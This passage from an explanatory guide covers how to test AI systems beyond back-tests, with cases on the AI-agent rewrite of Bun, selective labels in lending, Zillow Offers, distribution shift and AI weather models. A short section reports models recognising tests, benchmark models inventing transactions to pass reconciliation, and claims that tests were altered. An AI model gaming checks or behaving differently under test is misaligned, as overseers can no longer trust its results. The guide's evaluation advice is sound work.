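These tests detect only some faults. Renumbering the mesh points should leave the predicted flow unchanged. The surrogate passed this test exactly, but its design guarantees a pass whether or not it has learned anything. When Li and colleagues planted ten faults in the software, renumbering detected none of them, while the symmetry and flow-balance tests responded to different faults. A surrogate that predicted still water everywhere would pass all three tests. *Instrumented data for causal scientific machine learning* (Wilke, 2026) suggests a complementary test that does use reference results, in which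 the tester changes one physical parameter at a time, reruns the full simulation, and checks whether the surrogate's answer changes by the right amount.

### Comparing new software with old

When an AI system rewrites an existing program, the old version can supply the reference results. The tester runs both versions on the same inputs and compares the outputs. The tester first has to remove harmless differences, for example by giving both versions the same clock time and random seed. The comparison also needs a small tolerance for decimals, because adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Agreement shows that the new program behaves like the old one on those inputs, including any faults.

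*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a very large rewrite of this kind. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, contained 535,496 lines in the programming language Zig in early 2026. Programmers must manage memory themselves in Zig, and mistakes in doing so had caused crashes and memory leaks in Bun. In May, Sumner directed up to 64 AI agents at a time to translate Bun into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many such mistakes. The agents used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 and finished in 11 days. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so this account is not independent.

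Bun's developers had written its tests in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so the same tests could check both versions. The Linux suite had 60,624 tests containing about 1.39 million checks. In an early run, the Rust version failed tests in 972 files. The agents kept correcting the code until every test passed on six combinations of operating system and processor. They also reviewed one another's changes and caught some memory faults in code that compiled and looked plausible.

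Sumner says that the team skipped or deleted no tests. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* (2026) reports critics' claims that some tests were changed so that the Rust version would pass. Both statements can be true, because a test can be changed without being skipped or deleted. Some changes would be legitimate. One test required Bun to report an error when it read a file with 25,000 levels of nesting. The Rust version needed less memory for each level, so it read the file without an error and failed the test. To settle such disputes, the tester can save a copy of the tests before the rewrite begins and publish every later change with a reason.

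### What Bun's tests missed

By July, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the Rust version had introduced, all since corrected. Sumner explains four of them:

- In Zig, a check called `assert` always runs the code inside it. The Rust equivalent that the agents chose, `debug_assert!`, removes that code from the version that users receive. One such piece of code kept track of files for automatic reloading, so reloading sometimes broke for users while it still worked in the developers' version.
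- Some text formats use two bytes per character. When a file had an odd number of bytes, the old program ignored the last one and the new program crashed.
- The agents left a temporary value of 64 in place of 2,048 for the size of a storage block. This lowered the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.
- A function that turns colour codes into coloured text also processed the text between the codes. As a result, Bun printed the package name `oxfmt` as `oxfmtr`.

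None of these faults is hard to see once someone tries the right input. The tests passed because they lacked a case that exposed the fault, or did not check for it in the version that users would receive. The first fault shows why a tester should run the exact build that the firm will release.

If the 60,624 tests, all of which passed, were a random sample of the cases met in use, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of 0.005% on the failure rate. But they are cases that developers thought of, often because something had gone wrong before. The agents had also worked on the code until the tests passed, so the tests were tuning cases by the time Sumner adopted the new version. An unbiased score requires inputs that the agents never saw, such as a random sample of users' projects run through both versions. A test suite can also contain wrong or incomplete checks, as the faulty coding benchmarks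 did.

After adopting the Rust version, Sumner's team set up continuous fuzzing, in which a program generates huge numbers of unusual inputs and favours those that make new parts of the code run. About 100 billion runs of the components that read files and code led to around 15 proposed corrections. A fuzzer easily detects crashes, but it detects a wrong answer only if it has something to compare the answer with. The old version of Bun could have supplied the answers for comparison.

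Bun's Rust version has also had a forward test in daily use. Anthropic has shipped it inside Claude Code, its programming tool, since June. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in an installed copy of Claude Code. Sumner says hardly anyone noticed the change. This is good evidence that the features Claude Code uses work, but little evidence about the rest. In August, Piirainen complained in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* that the team had repeatedly postponed the stable release for everyone else and had more than 5,000 proposed changes waiting. The delays do not show that the translation was faulty, since the team was also adding other improvements.

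Comparing outputs also misses anything the tests do not measure. In one of Sumner's examples, both versions packaged the same project 2,000 times. The old version ended up using 6,745 MB of memory and the new one 609 MB. Comparing only the packaged files would miss this reduction, and would also miss an increase. If speed and memory matter, the tester needs limits for them as well.

### Why untested behaviour stays unverified

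Two programs can agree on every tested input and differ by any amount on others, because a program can contain separate instructions for each situation. Suppose an engineering firm has an AI system rewrite its beam-design software and runs both versions on 5,000 past projects. All the beams were shorter than 30 metres, but the old program uses a different formula for beams longer than 40 metres. If the AI system had copied that formula wrongly or left it out, the two versions could still agree on every project, and testing another 5,000 short beams would not reveal the error.

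A coverage tool lists the lines of code that never ran during the tests. In this example it would list the unused formula in the old program. But a line can run without anyone testing it properly. Bun's code for storing filenames may have run in thousands of tests with small projects that never came near the lower limit.

For a few properties, a proof can replace tests. Rust's compiler rules out certain memory faults for every possible input, except where a programmer marks code as "unsafe" and takes responsibility for it. By Sumner's count, about 4% of Bun's Rust code is marked this way. The compiler can't check whether a program does what it is supposed to do, so it accepted the wrong block size and the misprinted package name.

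As long as the firm's old beam program still works, it can produce a reference result for any input, not just those from past projects. The firm should generate results for beams of 39.9, 40 and 40.1 metres, for example, before it retires the program. An engineer should check the results for long beams by hand, because the formula for them may never have been used before.

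## Variables missing from the record

A back-test can have thousands of cases, correct reference results and no leakage, and still leave out a variable that determines the outcome. The simplest example is a variable that never changed during the test period.

Suppose a company uses an AI system to forecast the monthly interest on its 100 bank loans. The system receives each loan's balance but not the interest rate. For five years the bank charged 3% a year, so each month's interest was 0.25% of the balance. The system learned this ratio, and all 6,000 of its forecasts match the ledger to the cent. By the 3/n rule, its error rate should be below 0.05%. Then the bank raises the rate to 5%, and every forecast is 40% too low. On a loan of $1 million, the system still forecasts $2,500, but the bank charges $4,167.

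All 6,000 cases had the same interest rate, 3%. At that rate, multiplying the balance by 0.0025 gives the same answer as multiplying it by a twelfth of the current rate, so no test on that record can distinguish the two methods. More cases from the same five years would not have helped. The 3/n rule doesn't hold here because the rate never varied.

*When Predictive AI Fails in the Wild* (Scott, 2025) treats an omitted predictor as a model development fault, and a test too easy to expose such faults as a separate validation failure. A variable that stayed constant causes both problems. In this example, a careful tester could have found the variable by reading the loan agreement. Other missing variables are harder to find because they come from the firm's own past decisions or appear only when the firm starts using the system.

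### Outcomes that nobody observed

A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. Suppose it wants to replace its old approval rule with an AI model and has records of 1,000 applicants. The table includes the defaults that would have occurred if everyone had received a loan, which the lender can't know.

| Who would accept the applicant | Applicants | Defaults forecast by the new model | True defaults | Outcome on record |
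|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule and new model | 500 | 20 | 20 | Yes |
| Old rule only | 100 | 15 | 15 | Yes |
| New model only | 100 | 5 | 25 | No |
| Neither | 300 | 120 | 120 | No |

The back-test covers the 600 loans that the lender granted under its old rule. The model forecast 35 defaults among them, or 5.8%, and 35 occurred, so it passes. The model would also accept 600 applicants, and it forecasts that 25 of them, or 4.2%, will default. These results support switching to the model, but if the lender switches, 45 of the 600 accepted applicants, or 7.5%, will default, which is more than under the old rule.

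The error comes entirely from the 100 applicants whom only the new model accepts. Perhaps loan officers had phoned them, learned that their jobs were at risk, and refused them without recording why. Few of the accepted applicants with similar incomes and debts had jobs at risk, so the model learned that people with those incomes and debts usually repay.

*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes the selective labels problem as a form of missing data in which a past decision determines which cases have a known outcome.

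*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) measures the effect using rare data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain and had approved 1,967 applications at random. Of these borrowers, 66% fell behind for at least three consecutive months, compared with 39% of those accepted in the normal way. In a simulation, an estimate based on past accepted loans was that about 1.4% of the loans a model approved would be bad. On a representative sample of applicants, the figure was 21%. Most of the simulated applicants were bad risks, so this gap is probably larger than most lenders would see. On Monedo's data, estimates that ignored refused applicants were typically wrong by 3.6 percentage points.

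The most reliable remedy is to grant some loans at random. In the example, the lender could lend to 30 randomly chosen applicants from the 100 whom only the new model accepts. If their true default rate is 25%, there is a 90% chance of five or more defaults. If the model's estimate of 5% is right, the chance is below 2%. This assumes that defaults are independent and that future applicants will resemble these. The lender also has to wait for any defaults to happen and absorb the losses, with seven or eight defaults expected if the rate is 25%.

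A cheaper remedy is to give more weight to accepted applicants who resemble the refused ones. This assumes that the recorded information explains the old decisions, which is false if officers relied on unrecorded phone calls. Reweighting also can't help with kinds of applicant the lender never accepted. On Monedo's data, it improved two of the four performance estimates and made the other two worse.

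Lenders can also fill in the missing outcomes, a practice called reject inference. To evaluate a new model, Kozodoi and colleagues draw a random outcome for each refused applicant, using the default probability that an earlier model assigned. They score the new model on accepted and refused applicants together, then average the results over many draws. On Monedo's loans, this reduced the typical error in the estimated bad rate from 3.6 to 1.3 percentage points. In the simulation, it reduced the error from 20 points to 9, which is still large.

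This method assumes that the earlier probabilities are roughly right for refused applicants. If the earlier model also lacked the information from the phone calls, it might have given the 100 applicants a 5% chance of default too. Filling in their outcomes would then repeat the new model's mistake.

Engineers face the same problem when inspectors scrap suspect parts, because nobody learns how long those parts would have lasted. A model tested only on parts that passed inspection may be unsafe to use in place of the inspectors.

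### Outcomes that respond to the system

Past prices, payments and breakdowns were recorded before anyone acted on the new system's outputs. If acting on those outputs changes later prices, payments or breakdowns, the back-test evaluates the system under conditions that will end when the firm starts using it.

In trading, this effect is called market impact. Suppose a strategy gains 0.30% per trade in a back-test, but every $1 million it buys raises the average price it pays by 0.05%. A $1 million trade earns $2,500 instead of $3,000. A $6 million trade earns nothing, and a $10 million trade loses $20,000, although the back-test shows a gain of $30,000. The tester can subtract an estimate of the impact, but the estimate has to come from real orders of similar size, because historical prices don't include the effect of orders that nobody placed.

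People also adapt when a firm changes its rules. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relationships found in past data can break down when a government changes its policy, because people take the policy into account in their decisions. This argument, the Lucas critique, also applies to firms. Suppose a wholesaler has always charged a fee for late payment, and 95% of its customers pay on time. An AI system recommends dropping the fee because it brings in very little money. A replay of past payments without the fee shows only a small loss. But customers may have paid on time because of the fee, and some will pay later once it is gone.

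A forecast can change the outcome it predicts, an effect researchers call performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued that an authoritative, widely published economic forecast would influence the activity it predicted. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the example of a bank that uses its assessment of a borrower to set the interest rate, which then changes the borrower's finances.

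Suppose the default rate in a group of borrowers is 2% plus 0.6 times the bank's forecast, because a higher forecast leads to a higher interest rate. The bank used to forecast 2%, and 3.2% defaulted. A new model forecasts 3.2%, which matches the past default rate perfectly in a back-test. When the bank uses it, interest rates rise and 3.9% default. The bank retrains the model on the new results, and 4.4% default. After more rounds, the forecast settles at 5%, which produces a default rate of 5%.

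*Performative Prediction* reports that three scholars answered Morgenstern by showing that such a self-consistent forecast can exist if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. But an accurate forecast of this kind may still be a bad one to use. In the example, the old forecast of 2% was wrong but led to fewer defaults. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that forecasts can match the outcomes they help cause and still explain none of the variation between cases. A good score after launch therefore doesn't prove that the system is useful either.

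Borrowers may also learn what the model rewards. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that customers can change their financial details strategically until a credit model stops working. If a model favours people with low credit-card balances, for example, applicants can move their debt elsewhere for a few days. Few people in the old record did this, because they had no reason to.

Feedback can also make a good system look bad. Suppose an AI system warns that a pump will fail, and engineers replace the pump before it does. The warning then counts as a false alarm. On records from before the firm had the system, the same warning would have counted as correct, because the pump would have stayed in place and failed. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a measure called performative risk, which scores a model on the data that arises when people act on its predictions.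 A back-test can't supply that data, so the firm has to collect it in use or model how people will respond.

### Zillow's home-buying programme

Adverse selection occurs when the people who accept an offer tend to be those for whom it is too generous. Suppose a company's algorithm values 100 similar houses at $300,000 each. Half are worth $310,000 and half $290,000, because of noise, damp and other things the algorithm has no data on. Its average error on the 100 houses is zero. The company offers $300,000 for each. Forty owners of the worse houses accept, but only ten owners of the better ones do. The 50 houses it buys are worth $294,000 on average, so it overpays by $6,000 per house. If it lowers its offers, even fewer owners of good houses will accept.

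A back-test on past sales misses this loss because it includes houses whose owners would have refused the offer. The missing variable is the owner's decision, which depends on what the owner knows.

Zillow, a US property website, ran a programme called Zillow Offers that bought homes for cash, renovated them and resold them. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). On 2 November 2021, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close the programme and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for, and it forecast a further $240 million to $265 million of losses. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said home prices were far less predictable than the company had expected.

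On its earnings call that day, Zillow (2021) said the business depended on forecasting prices three to six months ahead, and that it had used historical data and many simulations to test whether it could do this. It aimed to keep its result per home within 2 percentage points of breaking even. Instead, the result went from a profit of 5.76% in the second quarter to an expected loss of 5% to 7% in the fourth. Zillow said its forecasts had lagged behind when prices rose quickly, and that the rise had then slowed sharply. It also blamed shortages of labour and supplies, which delayed renovations. Barton said it would be naive to assume that such disruptions would not happen again.

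Investors who sued Zillow give a different account. They allege that managers raised the algorithm's offers by up to 7% to buy homes faster, and that Zillow caused the renovation backlog by cutting contractors' pay. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (2024) summarises these allegations, which are not findings. If managers did raise the offers, a back-test of the algorithm's own prices would not have covered the prices Zillow paid. Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* reported in July 2026 that the trial would begin in September 2027.

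Adverse selection is a later interpretation by economists. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020), in *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?*, studied companies that bought homes by algorithm between 2013 and 2018. These companies avoided homes that were hardest to price from recorded features, and earned their lowest returns on the hard-to-price homes they did buy. Both findings are consistent with adverse selection.

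A 2022 revision of the paper discusses Zillow. In the researchers' model, adverse selection gets worse when homes sell quickly, because owners of good homes have little reason to accept a discount for speed. In a simulated market where homes typically sold in 30 days, about 80% of the purchases that had looked good to the buyer were of low quality. In June 2021, half of listed homes found a buyer within 30 days in about 67% of US metropolitan areas, up from 5% a year earlier. Buchak and colleagues conclude that conditions favored adverse selection, but decline to speculate on why Zillow expanded more aggressively than its competitors.

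Amit Seru, who co-wrote the paper, was less cautious when Kiger interviewed him for *Flip Flop* (2021). He said that Zillow had moved into unusual homes that were harder to value, and had bid above its own model's estimates for ordinary ones.

On the call, Barton also said that only about 10% of serious sellers who asked for an offer had sold to Zillow. He presented this as a limit on the size of the business, but with so few sellers accepting, adverse selection could also have been substantial. None of this shows how much of the loss came from adverse selection and how much from the turn in the market, higher bids or slow renovations.

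### When the test is the missing variable

Every case in a back-test is part of a test, unlike the cases a system handles in use. If the system behaves differently when it recognises a test, its score doesn't apply to ordinary work. As in the interest-rate example, a variable (here, whether the system is being tested) is constant throughout the record and changes on the first day of use.

OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness (signs that a model had recognised a test) rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run. This was a single run, and recognising a test does not necessarily change a model's answers. But testers can count only the awareness they detect, so a low rate does not prove that a model treats tests like real work. The problem matters more for general-purpose models that carry out long tasks than for a small classifier that can only pick an account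 code.

A system can also pass the check without doing the task. In AccountingBench, models passed reconciliation by inventing transactions, and the ledger feedback in FinBalance encouraged something similar. The score then measures how well the system meets the check, and the record is missing whether it did the work.

A single scoring decision can change a result by a factor of more than 20. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled human if the model completes such tasks half the time. In its June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR put the horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and at over 270 hours if it counts as success, though it did not consider the figures robust.

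A tester should define cheating before the test, report the score with and without the cases affected by cheating, and have an expert review a sample of the outputs that passed. In accounting, the expert would open the documents behind entries that reconcile. The tester can also draw cases from ordinary work, keep them in their usual format, and compare the system's behaviour in the test with its behaviour in daily use.

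### Looking for what is missing

The tester can start with the largest errors and ask the people who did the work what they knew that the system wasn't given. A loan officer may mention phone calls, or an accountant may say who paid the bill. The tester can also group the errors by variables the model doesn't use, such as date, branch or staff member. If most of the errors come from one branch, something about that branch is probably missing from the model's inputs.

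Examining errors won't reveal a variable that never changed, because it caused no errors. In the interest-rate example, all 6,000 forecasts were correct. The tester should also ask experts, without showing them the data, to list everything that determines the result, and then check how much each item varied during the test period. For the loans, the list would include the interest rate, and the tester would find that it was always 3%.

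Next, the tester can vary conditions that stayed constant in the record. If a rule or equation gives the correct answer, the tester can write new cases, such as the same loans at interest rates of 1%, 5% and 8%. If the variable differed between parts of the record, the tester can hold out a whole part for testing. Scott suggests this for an online tool that recommends clothing sizes, with a brand, season or type of garment as possible parts to hold out. Neither method shows how customers would respond to a fee or offer they have never encountered.

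Measuring the system's effect requires a controlled trial, in which the firm uses the system on randomly chosen cases and handles the rest as before. Scott explains that comparing users with non-users can mislead, because shoppers who choose to use a sizing tool may be the ones who are unsure of their size, and they would return more clothes anyway. Suppose unsure shoppers return 35% of their orders without the tool and 30% with it, while confident shoppers, who don't use it, return 20%. Users then return more than non-users, so the tool appears to cause returns. If the firm instead offers the tool to a random half of the unsure shoppers, it will find that the tool reduces returns from 35% to 30%. With one order per shopper, it would need about 1,400 shoppers in each half for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level.

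A small trial can still miss effects that depend on scale. A strategy that trades $100,000 a day may not move the price, and borrowers won't learn to manipulate a model that handles one application in fifty. The firm can expand its use of the system in stages and compare results at each one, or randomise whole towns or branches so that everyone in a local market faces the same system. Neither design tests the effect of anything that stays constant throughout the trial, such as the interest rate.

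## When conditions differ from the record

Suppose a system miscoded 1% of last year's invoices. It may do worse this year because it receives different invoices, or because the right codes for the same invoices have changed. Both are forms of distribution shift, but they require different remedies.

The mix of inputs can change while the correct result for each input stays the same, which statisticians call covariate shift. For example, a client might start importing goods, so customs invoices go from 1% to 10% of its paperwork.

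When the relation between inputs and correct results changes, inputs that look the same as before have different correct results. This is often called concept drift. Suppose a client that buys laptops for resale stops reselling them and starts giving them to its own staff. The invoices still come from the same supplier for the same models, but the right code is now office equipment instead of purchases. In trading, Etchepare explains in *Taking AI Out of the Vacuum* that a market signal can stop predicting prices once enough investors trade on it.

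### A limit on the added error

If each case has a loss between 0 (right) and 1 (wrong), then

error in use ≤ past error + total variation distance

The total variation distance between the old and new distributions is the largest difference between their probabilities for any set of cases. For a list of transaction types, the tester can calculate it by adding up the increases in share of the types that became more common. The error rate rises the most, by exactly this distance, if the system gets every case in those increases wrong and used to get every case they displaced right.

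Suppose a system has a 1% error rate, and then a new transaction type appears that makes up 10% of volume. The distance is 0.1, so the error rate can't exceed 11%. The exact worst case is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9%, which happens if the system gets every transaction of the new type wrong and still gets 1% of the others wrong.

The bound also covers a change in the relation between inputs and correct results, if a "case" means an input together with its correct result. If laptop invoices make up 5% of volume and all of them need a new code, the distance is 0.05 and the bound is 6%. A system that coded every laptop invoice correctly before the change and keeps using the old code will reach that bound.

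The bound has three practical limits:

- The past error is the true rate, not the test score. A test of 300 invoices with no errors supports a rate of about 1%, not zero.
- The loss needs a maximum. If an error costs at most £500, a distance of 0.1 adds at most £50 to the average cost per invoice. If one error could cost any amount, so could the shift.
- A harmless change can produce a huge distance. Every invoice next year will have a date that no invoice in the test had. If the date counts as part of the input, the distance is 1 and the bound allows any error rate. Leaving the date out gives a more useful figure, but only if the date doesn't affect the right code.

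### Reweighting past cases

The tester can often get a much better estimate for a changed mix by giving past cases the weights they will have in use. Suppose a client expands abroad:

| | Share in the test | Share in use | Error rate in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic invoices | 90% | 60% | 0.5% |
| Foreign invoices | 10% | 40% | 5.5% |

The error rate in the test was 1%. With the new shares, the rate becomes 0.6 × 0.5% + 0.4 × 5.5% = 2.5%. The total variation bound gives an upper limit of 31%, because it does not use the error rate measured on foreign invoices.

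Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. In a test of 1,000 invoices, each of the 100 foreign invoices gets a weight of 4 and each of the 900 domestic ones gets a weight of two thirds. By a standard approximation, the reweighted sample is only as informative as 500 equally weighted invoices.

Reweighting can't estimate the error rate on a transaction type that never appeared in the test. In the earlier example, the overall error rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.9% to 10.9%. The firm can narrow this range by checking a few new cases. If the system correctly codes all 30 of a random sample of the new type, its error rate on that type is below about 9.5% with 95% confidence. The overall rate is then at most about 1.9%.

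A broad category can also hide a gap in the record. For example, the foreign invoices in the test may all have been French, while the new ones are Japanese. For a similar reason, the droplet surrogate's error bars failed on measurements from other publications.

If the relation has changed, reweighting gives a wrong answer with no warning. The old laptop invoices still have the old code as their reference result, so the back-test scores the system as correct when it repeats that code.

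### What monitoring can detect

A firm can compare each month's invoices with those in the test, for example by supplier, currency, amount and wording. The comparison doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so it can start on the first day of use. If a type of invoice was rare or absent in the test, staff can check those invoices by hand until they have checked enough to estimate an error rate.

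Monitoring inputs can't detect a change that affects only the correct results. In the laptop example, the suppliers, amounts and descriptions are the same as before. Monitoring the system's outputs doesn't help either, because the same system gives the same codes to the same invoices. To detect the change, the firm has to obtain new reference results.

Suppose an accountant codes 100 randomly chosen invoices each month without seeing the system's answers, and the firm investigates if four or more of the accountant's codes differ from the system's. With an error rate of 1%, the firm would investigate in about 2% of months. If the laptop change raises the rate to 6%, it would investigate in 86% of months. For loans that take a year to default, the warning would come about a year late. Asking the client whether anything in the business has changed may be quicker, since the client knew about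 the laptops before the first invoice arrived.

### March 2020

In March 2020, the coronavirus pandemic caused much larger price swings than those in the previous 500 trading days, which many banks were using to forecast losses. The Federal Reserve (2021) found that banks' large losses sharply increased the number of value-at-risk exceptions. ISDA (2020), a derivatives trade association, reported that risk-weighted assets for market risk rose by 22% in the first quarter. The exceptions contributed to this rise, which increased the capital banks needed against trading losses.

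Under the rules, the same turbulence could raise a bank's capital requirement twice. Suppose a bank's value at risk rose from $10 million to $20 million as the March prices entered its data, and exceptions raised its multiplier from 3 to 4. Its requirement would rise from $30 million to $80 million. The higher value at risk alone would have raised it to $60 million. The Federal Reserve warned that demanding extra capital during a crisis can make markets more volatile.

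PwC's *Assessing the impact of COVID-19 on global market risk management* lists how supervisors responded. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority let banks offset the increase in required capital by holding less capital for risks outside their value-at-risk models. The US regulator of national banks let its banks use the multiplier they had on 31 December 2019. Australia's regulator let banks disregard exceptions from March and April 2020.

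These decisions don't change the test result, which is that the limits were too low for March 2020. A limit based on two calm years will be too low in a crash even if the bank has built the model correctly. A tester who removes the March 2020 days from the record loses the best evidence of how the system behaves in a crisis.

There is less evidence about banks' machine-learning models. The Bank of England surveyed 32 UK banks in August 2020, according to Central Banking's *Covid-19 highlighted machine learning model limits*. About 35% of them, or roughly 11 banks, reported that the pandemic had made their models perform worse, according to Finextra's *Bank machine learning models hit hard by Covid*. The banks were assessing their own models, and the figure doesn't show how much worse the models became. Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020) reported in *The impact of Covid on machine learning and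 data science* that the number of machine-learning applications had stayed the same or increased.

A pandemic can change both the mix and the relation. The mix changes if more loan applicants come from closed restaurants. The relation between income and default changes if lenders grant payment holidays, because borrowers who have lost their jobs can then stay out of arrears. The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* recommends more continuous monitoring and validation than one-off tests provide. To detect the effect of payment holidays, the monitoring would have to include new repayment outcomes.

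### AI weather models and broken records

Researchers have used weather records to test whether a system trained on past cases will always fail beyond their range, as these examples might suggest.

Physics-based weather models calculate how the atmosphere will change from equations of motion and heat. AI models learn from decades of past weather what tends to follow a given state of the atmosphere. The equations apply at 41°C just as they do at 39°C, but an AI model's training data may contain no example of 41°C at a particular place.

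*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, April 2026) was the first global assessment. It compared the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast from the European weather centre ECMWF. The records came from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which the AI models were also trained on. A value was a record if it went beyond every value for the same place and calendar month in 1979–2017. There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020. Each grid cell and time counted separately, so a single heatwave could produce many records.

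Across all weather in 2020, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES, but for record-breaking events HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time (how far ahead a forecast is made). The results for 2018 were similar. The AI models forecast too few records, and the further a temperature rose above the old record, the more they underestimated it. Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation. Co-author Sebastian Engelke said in a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology press release (KIT, 2026) that for the most extreme events "physics-based models remain indispensable".

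### How the score changed the ranking

The three AI models are deterministic, meaning they give one value for each place and time. Developers usually train such models to minimise average error, which pushes the forecasts towards the average of the possible outcomes.

Suppose the local record is 40°C, and tomorrow has a 20% chance of reaching 41°C and an 80% chance of reaching 38°C. Forecasting the average, 38.6°C, gives the lowest expected squared error, 1.44. Forecasting 41°C gives 7.2. But if the tester scores only the days that broke the record, 41°C looks perfect and 38.6°C is 2.4 degrees too low. Scoring this way rewards forecasters for predicting extremes that usually don't happen, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma.

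Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, add that even an ideal forecast of the average falls further short as the tester selects more extreme outcomes. So a growing shortfall doesn't by itself show that a model can't extrapolate. Zhang and colleagues knew about the forecaster's dilemma and ran other checks, including one that counted false alarms, and HRES did better in those too.

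*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) scored the same forecasts in several ways. Zhang also led the first assessment. The paper compared HRES with Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and a newer AI model, Aurora, on weather from 2022. It checked all four against the ECMWF analysis, the estimate of current weather that HRES starts from. The table converts the paper's results for heat into counts for every 1,000 records that occurred.

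| Model | Records forecast correctly | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 531 | 469 | 990 |
| GraphCast | 301 | 699 | 298 |
| Aurora | 268 | 732 | 112 |
| Pangu-Weather | 184 | 816 | 182 |

When Biegert and colleagues scored only the cases where a record occurred, HRES was generally the best model for heat, cold and wind. When they used a score that also counts false alarms, HRES was clearly the worst at longer lead times, and Aurora was generally the best. That score is also biased, because it can penalize a false alarm more than a miss of the same size. If the record is 40°C, forecasting 39°C on a day that reaches 41°C gets a penalty of 1 point, but forecasting 41°C on a day that reaches 39°C gets a penalty of 3.

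The right choice depends on how much each kind of mistake harms the user. Compared with Aurora, HRES caught 263 more heat records but raised 878 more false alarms, or 3.3 for each extra record. HRES is therefore the better choice for a hospital if a missed record does more than 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm, and Aurora is better if it does less. The hospital has no reason to choose Pangu-Weather over Aurora, which caught more records with fewer false alarms.

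A user of Aurora could also issue warnings when its forecast comes within a degree or two of the record. This would catch more records but cause more false alarms. After correcting for systematic errors of this kind, Biegert and colleagues found that the four models' forecasts contained roughly the same information about extremes, although Pangu-Weather's contained the least.

The choice of reference data can also reverse the ranking. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues checked the AI models against ERA5 but HRES against the ECMWF analysis. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the test for 2020 on a coarser grid, using the same reference for every model. In two-day forecasts of heat and cold records, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES when the reference was ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when the reference was the ECMWF analysis. For wind records, HRES had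 smaller errors than the AI models with either reference.

### Forecasts that give probabilities

A probabilistic model produces many forecasts, called members, for the same day. If 10 of 50 members exceed the record, the forecast probability of a record is 20%. This avoids the problem of forecasting only the average. Zhang and colleagues had tested only deterministic models. In slides from May 2026, they described an evaluation of probabilistic models as ongoing.

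In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, published in October, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) tested WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2 on temperatures over land in 2022, from 12 hours to five days ahead. They compared the two models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, the IFS, with and without a standard statistical correction. The table gives the Brier score, which is the average squared error of the forecast probabilities, measured against the ECMWF analysis.

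| | IFS | Corrected IFS | WeatherGen | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement over the IFS on heat records, three days ahead | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Heat records hotter than every member | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |

The AI models did better than the original IFS on both measures. The corrected IFS caught about as many records as the AI models, but it predicted records about 40% more often than they occurred, which helps to explain its worse Brier score.

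Wessel and colleagues then changed the reference dataset. ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records for 2022 and the ECMWF analysis contained 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. With ERA5 as the reference, the IFS had a better Brier score for records three days ahead, while the AI models did better at three and a half days, when it was daytime over most land. They also compared the forecasts with measurements from 5,778 weather stations, which neither AI model had trained on directly. WeatherNext 2 improved on the IFS by 10% at three days and 19% at three and a half, and WeatherGen by 7% and 16%. This is the strongest evidence in the dispute for heat, although it comes from one year and the stations also feed into both reference datasets.

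Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind in 2022, from two to ten days ahead. Their main score measures both the chance of a record and its size, and includes false alarms. With ERA5 as the reference, the AI models improved on the IFS two days ahead by 18–34% for heat records and 34–41% for cold. At ten days, the gains shrank to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold. For wind at two days, three models improved on the IFS by 16–19%, but the small GenCast-mini was 29% worse.

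For the most extreme heat, the AI models' advantage grew to between 55% and 62% two days ahead. But this was based on only 28 cases, and it came mostly from avoiding false alarms. The IFS predicted such heat about eight times as often as ERA5 recorded it. In the 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 18% worse than the IFS's. With the ECMWF analysis as the reference, the three models trained only on ERA5 generally did worse than the IFS on heat that barely exceeded the record, but mostly did better on more extreme heat.

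A temperature that breaks a local record may still be within the range of an AI model's training data. On 19 July 2022, London was hotter than every IFS member had forecast 12 hours earlier, but the AI models had given temperatures close to the observed one a substantial probability. Temperatures that would break London's record are common in Seville, and a global model trains on data from both cities. Van Velthoven and colleagues acknowledge this general limit on their test, which shows skill beyond local records but not necessarily in kinds of weather that are new everywhere.

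### Cyclones and extreme rain

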